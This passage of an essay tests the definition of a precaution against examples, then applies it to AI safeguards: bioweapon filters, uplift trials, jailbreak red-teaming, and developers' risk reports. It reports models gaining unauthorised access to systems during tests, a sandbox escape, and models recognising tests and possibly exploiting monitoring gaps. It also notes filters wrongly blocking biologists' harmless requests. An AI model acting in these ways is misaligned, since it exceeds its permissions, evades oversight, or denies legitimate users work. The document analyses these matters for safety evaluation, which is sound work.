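Shipowners used to protect hulls from barnacles with paint containing tributyltin (TBT). The compound also damaged oysters and made female sea snails grow male sex organs, which stopped many from breeding. France restricted the paint in 1982, after years of damage to the oyster farms in Arcachon Bay, but a worldwide ban took effect only in 2008. Sandin quotes Santillo, Johnston and Langston, who wrote in 2002 that it would be difficult to call any of the action on TBT so far precautionary, because it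 followed "extensive documentation of ecological impacts". They agreed that the action had helped with the worst problems.

Their complaint is about timing, and it does not suggest the restrictions were a mistake. Whether the restrictions count as a precaution also depends on the stated harm. Biologists had already found damage to snails in busy harbours, so restricting the paint was not a precaution against that. But it could have been a precaution for a remote bay with few ships, if nobody knew whether enough TBT would build up there to do damage.

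### How the arithmetic changes the verdict

Sandin does not put a number on "highly probable", and any number would be hard to apply because the probability of a harm depends on the period we consider. Suppose a river has a 2 percent chance of flooding a certain house each year, whatever happened in earlier years. A householder who hires a pump for one winter is clearly taking a precaution. But the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64 percent, over fifty years, and about 95 percent over 150 years. It would be strange if a flimsy wall that needs replacing every year were a precaution, but a wall that lasts 150 years were not because a flood is almost certain in that time.

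We can avoid the worst of this by specifying the period when we define the harm, before calculating anything. Otherwise a critic can choose a century and a defender a week to suit their arguments. For a safeguard that people review every year, one year is a natural choice. The solid wall then counts as a precaution against a flood next year but not against a flood at some time in its life, though the wall is equally good under either description.

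Whether something counts as a precaution also depends on whether we judge measures separately or together. Most skydivers carry a main parachute and a reserve. A skydiver who left the reserve at home would probably be fine, because main parachutes rarely fail, so the reserve is a precaution. She would probably also survive if she left the main parachute at home and jumped with the reserve, so each parachute is a precaution as long as she has the other. The two together are not a precaution, because she would almost certainly die if she jumped with neither.

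The same thing happens with layers of security. Suppose five independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts to misuse a system:

| Safeguards in place | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| All five | (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 3.1% |
| Four | (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 6.3% |
| None | 100% |

A single attempt will probably fail even if one safeguard is missing, but it is certain to succeed if all five are. Each safeguard is therefore a precaution against that attempt, although the whole set is not. The form in the first step partly deals with this problem, because its last entry records what would happen if people left out the measure but kept all their other protections. Someone still has to decide whether "the measure" is one filter or an entire safety programme. Dividing a programme into small parts is also risky, because each part can look dispensable. If a company dropped the five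 safeguards one at a time, each step would only double the success rate, but after the fifth every attempt would succeed.

### Does the upper limit matter?

A near-certain harm calls for more action than an uncertain one, so it would be absurd to drop a measure because the danger had turned out to be too likely, but a careless rule could have that effect. If we read the Wingspread statement's "precautionary measures" in Sandin's sense, the duty to take them would lapse just as the evidence became overwhelming, and a factory owner could argue that he had no such duty because his waste was certain to poison the river. The statement was obviously not meant to allow this, since it calls for action even if the science is incomplete. A well-written rule would require people to prevent known harms as well as to take precautions against uncertain ones.

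If a measure fails this step only because the harm is nearly certain, it makes sense to stop calling it a precaution and go on to ask whether it works. The label affects how people should argue for the measure. If a paint is known to sterilise snails, people who want to ban it can cite that harm and don't need a precautionary principle. If the harm is only suspected, they have to explain why the suspicion is good enough to act on, and should expect to review the ban when more evidence comes in.

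### How credible the danger must be

People argue far more about the lower limit. In 2003, the philosopher David Resnik proposed that precautionary measures should address *plausible* threats. He distinguished plausibility from probability, since a threat can be plausible before anyone has enough data to estimate how likely it is. To judge plausibility, he suggested asking what scientists ask about an untested hypothesis, such as whether it fits what we already know, resembles causes we understand, has a precedent, and is reasonably precise. If a new solvent has nearly the same structure as one that causes liver damage, the threat is plausible even if nobody has tested the new one. The evil spirits that worry the dancing worker are implausible by almost all of these criteria.

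Resnik's questions favour familiar dangers, because a new kind of harm has no precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Nothing like it had happened before, but the hypothesis fitted known chemistry and was precise enough to test. Dismissing it for lack of a precedent would have been a mistake, so a threat should not have to meet all of Resnik's criteria. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose rule for choosing between options is part of the fifth step, also considers only outcomes that are in some sense "realistic". That word leaves more to the user's judgment than Resnik's list does.

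Wherever we set the standard of evidence, we will make mistakes. Suppose regulators screen 1,000 new chemicals, 50 of which are harmful. If they demand strong evidence, they might flag 20 of the harmful chemicals and 5 harmless ones. If they accept weaker evidence, they might flag 45 of the harmful chemicals and 150 harmless ones. The weaker standard reduces missed dangers from 30 to 5 but adds 145 false alarms. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error, but until regulators have them, they must choose which kind to reduce.

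I would rather keep a minimum standard of plausibility here for every harm, however bad. If the standard kept falling as the harm got worse, it would eventually admit the claim that a bow tie might end the world. Missing a deadly chemical does matter more than missing one that causes a rash, which is some reason to accept weaker evidence for worse harms, but I would account for severity when weighing the measure's drawbacks.

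### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s the European Union banned the use of growth hormones in beef production. The United States objected that the hormones posed no risk to human health and that the ban had no scientific basis. Sandin treats this as a dispute about part (a). In effect, the Americans denied that the ban was a precaution, because they thought Europe lacked good reasons to believe that the hormones might cause harm.

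Sandin's definition allows what counts as "good reasons" to depend on a culture, and this case shows a difficulty with that. If European standards applied to Europe and American standards to America, both governments could be right and would have nothing to discuss. But both were appealing to the same toxicology, so it makes more sense to judge them by a standard they shared.

The World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled against the ban in 1998 because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The appeal body accepted that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, but not on the theoretical doubt that remains about every substance however long people study it. This is close to the distinction between a credible danger and a merely possible one. In 2003 the EU made the ban permanent for one hormone, oestradiol, and provisional for five others while it sought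 more evidence. Whatever the merits of the science, a provisional ban is a reasonable response to doubt, as long as someone actually looks for the evidence.

### Honest ignorance and cultivated ignorance

It is equally poor reasoning to conclude that a technology is safe because nobody has shown it is dangerous, or that it might kill us because nobody has shown it is safe. Failing to find a danger is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would have found it. If a surveyor lifts every floorboard and reports no woodworm, that is good evidence that the house has none, but the same report after a glance from the doorway is almost no evidence at all.

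Some organisations have a reason to keep a danger uncertain. Suppose a paint company has promised to withdraw any product that tests show harms snails. If it never runs the tests, its managers can sincerely say that they do not know of any harm. They can even describe a cheap gesture, such as a warning on the tin, as a precaution against an uncertain danger. Sandin's definition does not rule this out, because it covers only the reasons an agent has, not those the agent took care to avoid acquiring.

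An assessment of whether the danger is uncertain should include evidence that the organisation could have obtained at a reasonable cost. Its doubt is more likely to be genuine if it has already done the cheap tests, publishes unfavourable results, and has said in advance which result would change its mind. The doubt is more suspicious if the organisation abandons a study after bad early results or keeps them from the people who would have to act.

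Changing the default also helps. If the company had to withdraw the paint *unless* tests showed it to be harmless, the company would no longer benefit from avoiding the tests, though it would then have an incentive to choose easy ones. Anthropic used a default of this kind in 2025, when it activated stronger safeguards because, it said, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

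### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When models scored below biologists on tests of biological knowledge, developers could reasonably conclude that the models probably could not teach a beginner to make a weapon. METR (2026), in an essay by a researcher who worked on a large laboratory trial, explains that this argument no longer works because models now outperform experts on most such tests. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists scored an average of 22 percent on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent.

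A high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score was of safety, because someone who gets correct advice may still contaminate the cells. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity", in which the quick tests support no strong case either way. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial but says the results are still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

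Anthropic's support for the trial counts against the suspicion that it was deliberately staying uncertain. Leaving the question open for years would be harder to excuse. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. It proposes running similar trials about twice a year.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners do practical work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group, of 76 people, could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally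 block dangerous answers.

The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received only safety training and, before the groups were formed, four hours of training on how to use AI. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them.

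Only four people in the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with five in the other group. This surprised almost everyone. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions:

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
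|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect of AI on beginners' success. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose we had thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. A trial like this would miss a real doubling 64 percent of the time, and would find no significant effect about 95 percent of the time if there was none. After such a result, the probability of a doubling would be 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 percent, down from 50. The actual result is slightly stronger evidence against a doubling,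 because the AI group did a little worse, but it is still far from proof of safety.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a considerable advantage).

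The trial may also be a poor guide to a real attack. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials, which made the work easier in some ways. But they were beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial did not measure how much such people would gain.

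### Why the beginners failed

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If that explanation is right, better models may not make much difference.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues went through the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found a different problem (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). In the DNA task, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. But many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Of those, 12 (41 percent)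 succeeded, which suggests that the beginners were better at lab work than the headline result implied. Many had failed at a problem that could be solved on a computer, often after bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

Beginners already get much more help from AI with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The paper's figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds, so accuracy rose by a slightly smaller factor. AI gave no clear benefit on one long virology task, perhaps because every participant had received the key scientific paper. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience offers little protection anyway,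 because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

Together, these findings satisfy part (a) for the weapons filter in the first step. The models have the relevant knowledge, they helped with some practical steps, and at least some of the errors that held people back were temporary. The findings do not show that an attack is likely, but part (a) does not require that.

### An uncertain ability and an uncertain attack

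The evidence also doesn't place the filter near the upper limit, where the harm would be near certain. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent before they learned the result of the trial and 0.2 percent afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which half the participants succeeded, the median rose only to 1.3 percent. These forecasts assumed that developers use safeguards, and they covered a bigger disaster than the filter's stated harm of 1,000 deaths. The relevant figure without the filter could therefore be a good deal higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to make the harm near certain.

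Anthropic was unsure whether its models had crossed a capability threshold, which is not quite the uncertainty that makes a measure a precaution. The uncertainty criterion concerns whether an attack would happen without the safeguard, and that can remain doubtful even when everyone agrees on what the model can do.

By September 2026 the first kind of doubt had largely gone. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A filter against such help can still be a precaution, since an attack remains far from certain. The ambiguity now concerns a higher threshold, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic thinks that its model does not reach it, "with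 some uncertainty". An outside review by MCNAIR points out that the tests for this judgment may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

Later trials have not yet settled how much newer models help people in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two other laboratory trials, both from 2025, with eight and ten participants. In November 2026 the developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, by asking beginners to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small and its results as not statistically significant, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.

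## Fourth step: ask for good reasons to think the measure works

In the late 1840s, London's sanitary authorities tried to protect the city from cholera by flushing its sewers into the Thames. Most leading doctors thought foul air spread the disease, so getting rid of whatever smelled made sense. But cholera spreads through dirty water, and many Londoners drank from the river, so the flushing probably made the epidemic worse.

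Part (b) of the good-reasons criterion requires "externally good" reasons to think that a measure helps. The London authorities had such reasons, because the best medicine of their day supported flushing the sewers. The flushing was therefore a precaution against cholera by Sandin's definition, even though it was disastrous.

A measure can be a precaution even if it turns out not to work. If only measures that work counted, nobody would know whether they were taking a precaution until the science was complete, and precautionary principles are meant for the period before that.

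### Whose standards count

Sandin also lets the standard vary between cultures, which is harder to accept. Suppose the dancing worker moved to a town where everyone, including the doctors, believed that spirits live in solvents. His reasons would be good by the standards of his culture, so the dance would apparently become a precaution without protecting him any better. In the dispute over hormones in beef, both governments could appeal to the same toxicology, but nobody in this town would disagree with the dancer.

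We could accept this result and say that the worker is no more foolish than the London authorities were, and that perhaps "precaution" just means a reasonable attempt. That is tolerable when we are judging a person, but less so when a government or company uses the word to justify a measure that other people have to rely on.

A better response is to prefer standards that let people discover their mistakes. London's doctors were wrong about foul air, but officials recorded who died of cholera and where. In 1854 the physician John Snow used these records to compare houses supplied by two water companies. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by the company that drew water from a filthy stretch of the Thames, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the company that had moved its intake upstream. People who accepted the ordinary standards of London medicine could therefore discover that sewage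 in the river was killing them. In the imaginary town, nobody compares workers who dance with workers who don't. This test is stricter than anything in Sandin's paper, but it explains why the state of modern science is a better standard than local opinion.

The standard for good reasons must also be independent of the agent, which may be a whole company. Even if all 3,000 employees of an AI developer are convinced that its weapons filter works, that is still only the agent's own belief. The developer needs reasons that would persuade a competent outsider.

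### When there is no settled science

Competent outsiders do not yet agree on what would count as good evidence about some of the dangers AI developers want to prevent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026) describes the science of how people might lose control of AI systems as nascent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks most of the developers' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove.

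Demanding the kind of proof that a mature science can provide would rule out every measure and give developers an excuse to do nothing. But accepting whatever is normal in the field would let developers set their own standard. Cotra proposes producing much more concrete evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's verdict.

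Older disciplines can also supply standards that don't depend on a theory of AI. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised many tests for "scheming", in which an AI secretly does things its developers do not want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute complained that many of them relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions. It compared them to research in the 1970s in which researchers read too much into stories of chimpanzees using sign language.

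Researchers who design such tests reply that extreme examples show what a model can do, even if it would rarely do it. This is a fair defence of a test for danger, because one clear example is enough to show that something is possible, but it would not be a good defence of a safeguard, which may work once and fail the next ten times.

### Four kinds of reason

The reasons people give for a measure are usually of four kinds, listed here with the strongest first:

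| Reason | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test that the measure could have failed | How often the measure works under the conditions of the test | Whether real conditions are similar |
| A record from comparable cases | That the measure has gone along with less harm in real use | Whether the cases are comparable, and whether something else prevented the harm |
| A known mechanism | How the measure could interrupt the route to the harm | How large the effect is, and whether something cancels it |
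| Expert judgement | What informed people make of the other evidence | Whether they are right, especially if they rarely learn the outcome |

A mechanism ranks below a test because measures with plausible mechanisms often fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats that can lead to sudden death. The drugs did suppress these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo. In the results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

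Understanding how a measure works is sometimes enough reason to think it will work. Nobody needs a trial to learn that a parachute slows a fall, because there are few steps between opening it and landing safely, and engineers have measured all of them. An AI safeguard is harder to judge this way because it acts on a model that researchers only partly understand, and the people it is meant to stop will change their behaviour in response.

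Records come from real use, but it is hard to tell from them what caused the outcome. Households with smoke alarms may have fewer fatal fires partly because people who buy alarms are also less likely to smoke in bed. Expert judgement is most reliable where experts soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. The virologists who predicted the result of the laboratory trial in the previous step had no such practice, and their forecasts were far too high.

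The worker could put even the dance to the strongest kind of test by dancing in alternate weeks and measuring the solvent in his blood. If the level was the same whether or not he danced, he would have an externally good reason to stop.

### How large an effect must be

The effect of a measure is the difference between two probabilities over the same period:

*effect = probability of the harm without the measure − probability of the harm with it*

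For example, if a harm has a 3 percent probability and a measure prevents it one time in three, the measure lowers the probability to 2 percent, so its effect is one percentage point.

The invented weapons filter needs a longer calculation, and the figures here are also invented. Suppose that, without the filter, there is a 10 in 10,000 chance each year that people without specialist training kill more than 1,000 people with a biological weapon. Half of that risk comes from people who would succeed without the model's help, which leaves 5 in 10,000. The filter stops 90 percent of the people who depend on the model, but a third of those it stops find equally good help elsewhere. The effect is then:

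5 in 10,000 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 3 in 10,000

A filter that stops 90 percent of the people who try to misuse the model has reduced the yearly risk of an attack by 30 percent, from 10 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000.

The 90 percent in this calculation refers to people, but developers often count answers, which can make a filter look much better. Suppose the filter misses 10 percent of dangerous answers, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) of getting at least one through. The developer should also say what it does about people who keep trying, such as closing their accounts.

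Sandin's phrase "at least contribute" sets no minimum effect. A minimum would be awkward because many useful measures are made of tiny parts. One sandbag does almost nothing to hold back a river, but 500 make a wall, and it would be odd to call the wall a precaution but deny that any bag contributed to it. It is simpler to count any effect above zero, as long as there are good reasons to believe in it, and to state the size of the effect when calling the measure a precaution. If the size were left out, a developer could truthfully call a filter that stops one attacker in a thousand a precaution, and most people would imagine a much more effective filter.

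Small effects are also hard to confirm. At a risk of 10 in 10,000 a year, we expect about one attack in a thousand years, so nobody can measure the filter's effect by counting attacks. Tests have to measure an earlier step, such as how many dangerous answers reach the user, and the other figures in the calculation remain estimates.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the developer sends the filtered model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and no dangerous answer reaches the user. The failure rate could still be 1 percent, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. Statisticians use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with the usual 95 percent confidence. To show that the rate is below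 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers thought of ten kinds of request and worded each in 30 ways, and the filter treats all 30 wordings of a request alike, they have in effect run only ten trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 26 percent.

The trials must also test the filter and not some other protection. If the model would have refused 270 of the requests by itself, the filter was tested on only 30 dangerous answers, and it could still miss about 10 percent of such answers. The developer can check how many requests the model refuses by itself by running the same requests with the filter switched off.

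Representative trials are the hardest to arrange, because people who want a weapon will look for requests that the filter misses. A random sample of past requests may contain none of these. Developers therefore pay skilled testers, known as red teamers, to try to get past a safeguard. If the testers fail, that is better evidence that the safeguard works than a random sample with no misses, but only if they are about as able and persistent as the people the developer is worried about.

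Similar arithmetic applies when a company searches its own records and finds nothing. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

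Checking that a search can find known cases is good practice, and it would be a reasonable step for the dancer's employer. But finding four out of four is compatible with a search that misses up to 53 percent of such incidents. (This is the exact 95 percent confidence bound, because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials.) All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble each other more than they resemble incidents the search could have missed.

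### Two filters with the same weakness

A developer worried that its filter misses some dangerous answers can add a second filter. If each filter misses 10 percent of dangerous answers and their misses are independent, only 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent, will get past both. This is much cheaper than building a single filter that misses 1 percent.

But filters often miss the same things, particularly if their developers trained them on the same examples. Suppose half of each filter's misses have a shared cause. Then 5 percent of dangerous answers get past both filters for that reason. Among the remaining 95 percent, each filter misses another 5 percent of the original total, which is 5/95 or about 5.3 percent of what remains. These misses are independent, so both happen together in 0.95 × (5/95)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.3 percent, of all cases. The total is about 5.3 percent:

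| Protection | Share of dangerous answers missed |
|---|---|
| One filter | 10% |
| Two filters, independent misses | 1% |
| Two filters, half of each filter's misses shared | 5.3% |

The second filter still helps, but it catches only about half of the answers the first one misses, when the developer might have expected it to catch nine tenths. The developer can check for this by testing both filters on the same answers and counting how many get past both. Out of 1,000 dangerous answers, about 10 should get through if the misses are independent and about 53 if half are shared, so the difference is easy to detect.

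Layers that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several such layers. During training, OpenAI confines its models to isolated computing environments called sandboxes, runs these inside virtual machines, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also monitors what the models do. OpenAI says its models' escape from a test environment in July 2026 showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

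Even very different layers can share a weakness if the model itself is the cause. For example, a model may recognise when someone is testing it and behave differently, which is called evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic is concerned its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. This would make behavioural tests less informative. Anthropic adds that models may also understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, and might then be able to exploit the gaps. In that case, a developer that multiplied the failure rates of its tests and its monitoring, as though they were independent, would underestimate the chance that both fail.

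### Published tests of AI safeguards

Developers and government testers have published several tests of filters like the invented one. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. They offered rewards to 183 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get a protected model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but this prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical.

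Sharma and colleagues then built a version that blocked fewer harmless requests, and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Without the filters, 86 percent of the attacks succeeded, and with them 4.4 percent did. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It matters who does the testing, because a safeguard that stopped most of the automated attacks failed within a week against determined people.

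Anthropic has since improved the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that red teamers attacked for more than 1,700 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers safeguards from several developers. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but finding one was taking them longer.

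| Test | Design | Result | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, ten forbidden questions | No universal jailbreak | Too many for practical use |
| Sharma and colleagues, revised version | 10,000 computer-generated attacks | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic, not statistically significant |
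| Cunningham and colleagues | Over 1,700 hours of red teaming, eight forbidden questions | No attack drew answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model's | 0.05% of ordinary traffic |
| AI Security Institute | Expert attacks on two models released six months apart | Time to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours | None given |

These results are good reasons to think that such filters make misuse harder. They do not establish a failure rate, because a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours may take a beginner months, and nobody knows how many experts or beginners will try.

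Tests by a safeguard's own designers deserve some suspicion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90 percent succeeded against most of the defences. These were research proposals, not the filters in the table, but in either case a weak safeguard can pass a test that uses only older attacks.

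The last column of the table is necessary because a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect safety score. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

A rate of wrongly blocked requests such as 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, is an average over everyone who uses the model, so it can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a working biologist, and all the wrongly blocked requests are theirs. The filter would then block half of what biologists ask. The real proportion is surely lower, but biologists do complain. In a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that missing very few dangerous requests means blocking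 a significant number of harmless ones. He adds that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and that competitors use this to win customers. A developer should therefore report the rate for the people its filter is most likely to affect.

A test also doesn't cover the times when a safeguard is not working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own assessment of its risks, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that do the filtering, and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. If a filter that misses 1 percent of dangerous answers is absent from a tenth of the traffic, the overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11 percent. Checking that the filter is switched on everywhere would then do more good than any improvement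 to the filter.

### Better scores without better behaviour

The heart drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats but did not reduce deaths. AI developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave well and then measure its behaviour with a test that resembles the training.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using older Claude models. In one of their tests, a model faces fictional dilemmas and may misbehave. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its score on this test, but not its behaviour in separate audits. Other kinds of training carried over to very different situations. For example, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice on a dilemma is quite different from facing one. Training on documents that explain how Claude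 should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

The test scores alone could not have shown which training carried over and which did not. An improved score is therefore a good reason to believe a measure works only if the test differs enough from whatever the developer used to build the measure. One way to achieve this is to keep some tests secret from the people who train the model, as schools keep exam papers secret from students.

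There is also evidence that imperfect tests can be useful. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how models responded to warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This surprised OpenAI, which had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. But models that scored better in the test also tended to behave better in real use. The test could therefore help a developer choose the better of two models, even though it gave the wrong figure for how often either would ignore a warning. Comparing models this way is enough for part (b), which asks only whether a measure makes the harm less likely, but a developer would also need an accurate figure to claim that the remaining risk is acceptable.

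### When the risk is low for another reason

Evidence that a risk is low does not show that a safeguard works, because the risk might have been just as low without it. For example, a knee-high fence may hold a lion cub for a year without an escape. Visitors are safe during that year, but the fence contributes little to their safety, and the zoo would be unwise to keep the same fence when the lion is fully grown.

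Anthropic's risk reports on its own models show how easily the claim that risk is low can be confused with the claim that safeguards work. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned. Only two are mainly about whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One of these is the cautious claim that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if a model had a widespread misaligned disposition that Anthropic had not discovered. The overall conclusion that the risk is low could be right even if the safeguards did very little.

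METR described roughly that situation in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk from the models covered by the report was low, mainly because of their limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not directly test the monitoring.

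The effect formula shows why the reason for a low risk matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and that the safeguards remove a fifth of this risk, leaving 0.08 percent. If a more capable model would have a 10 percent chance without safeguards, the same safeguards would leave 8 percent. They would still satisfy part (b), but anyone who took the 0.08 percent as proof of their strength would be badly surprised by the 8 percent.

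METR had separated conclusions from evidence in the same way earlier in the year. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

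A second review covered sabotage, meaning harm from the model's own misaligned actions. METR judged the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. It suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened Anthropic's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

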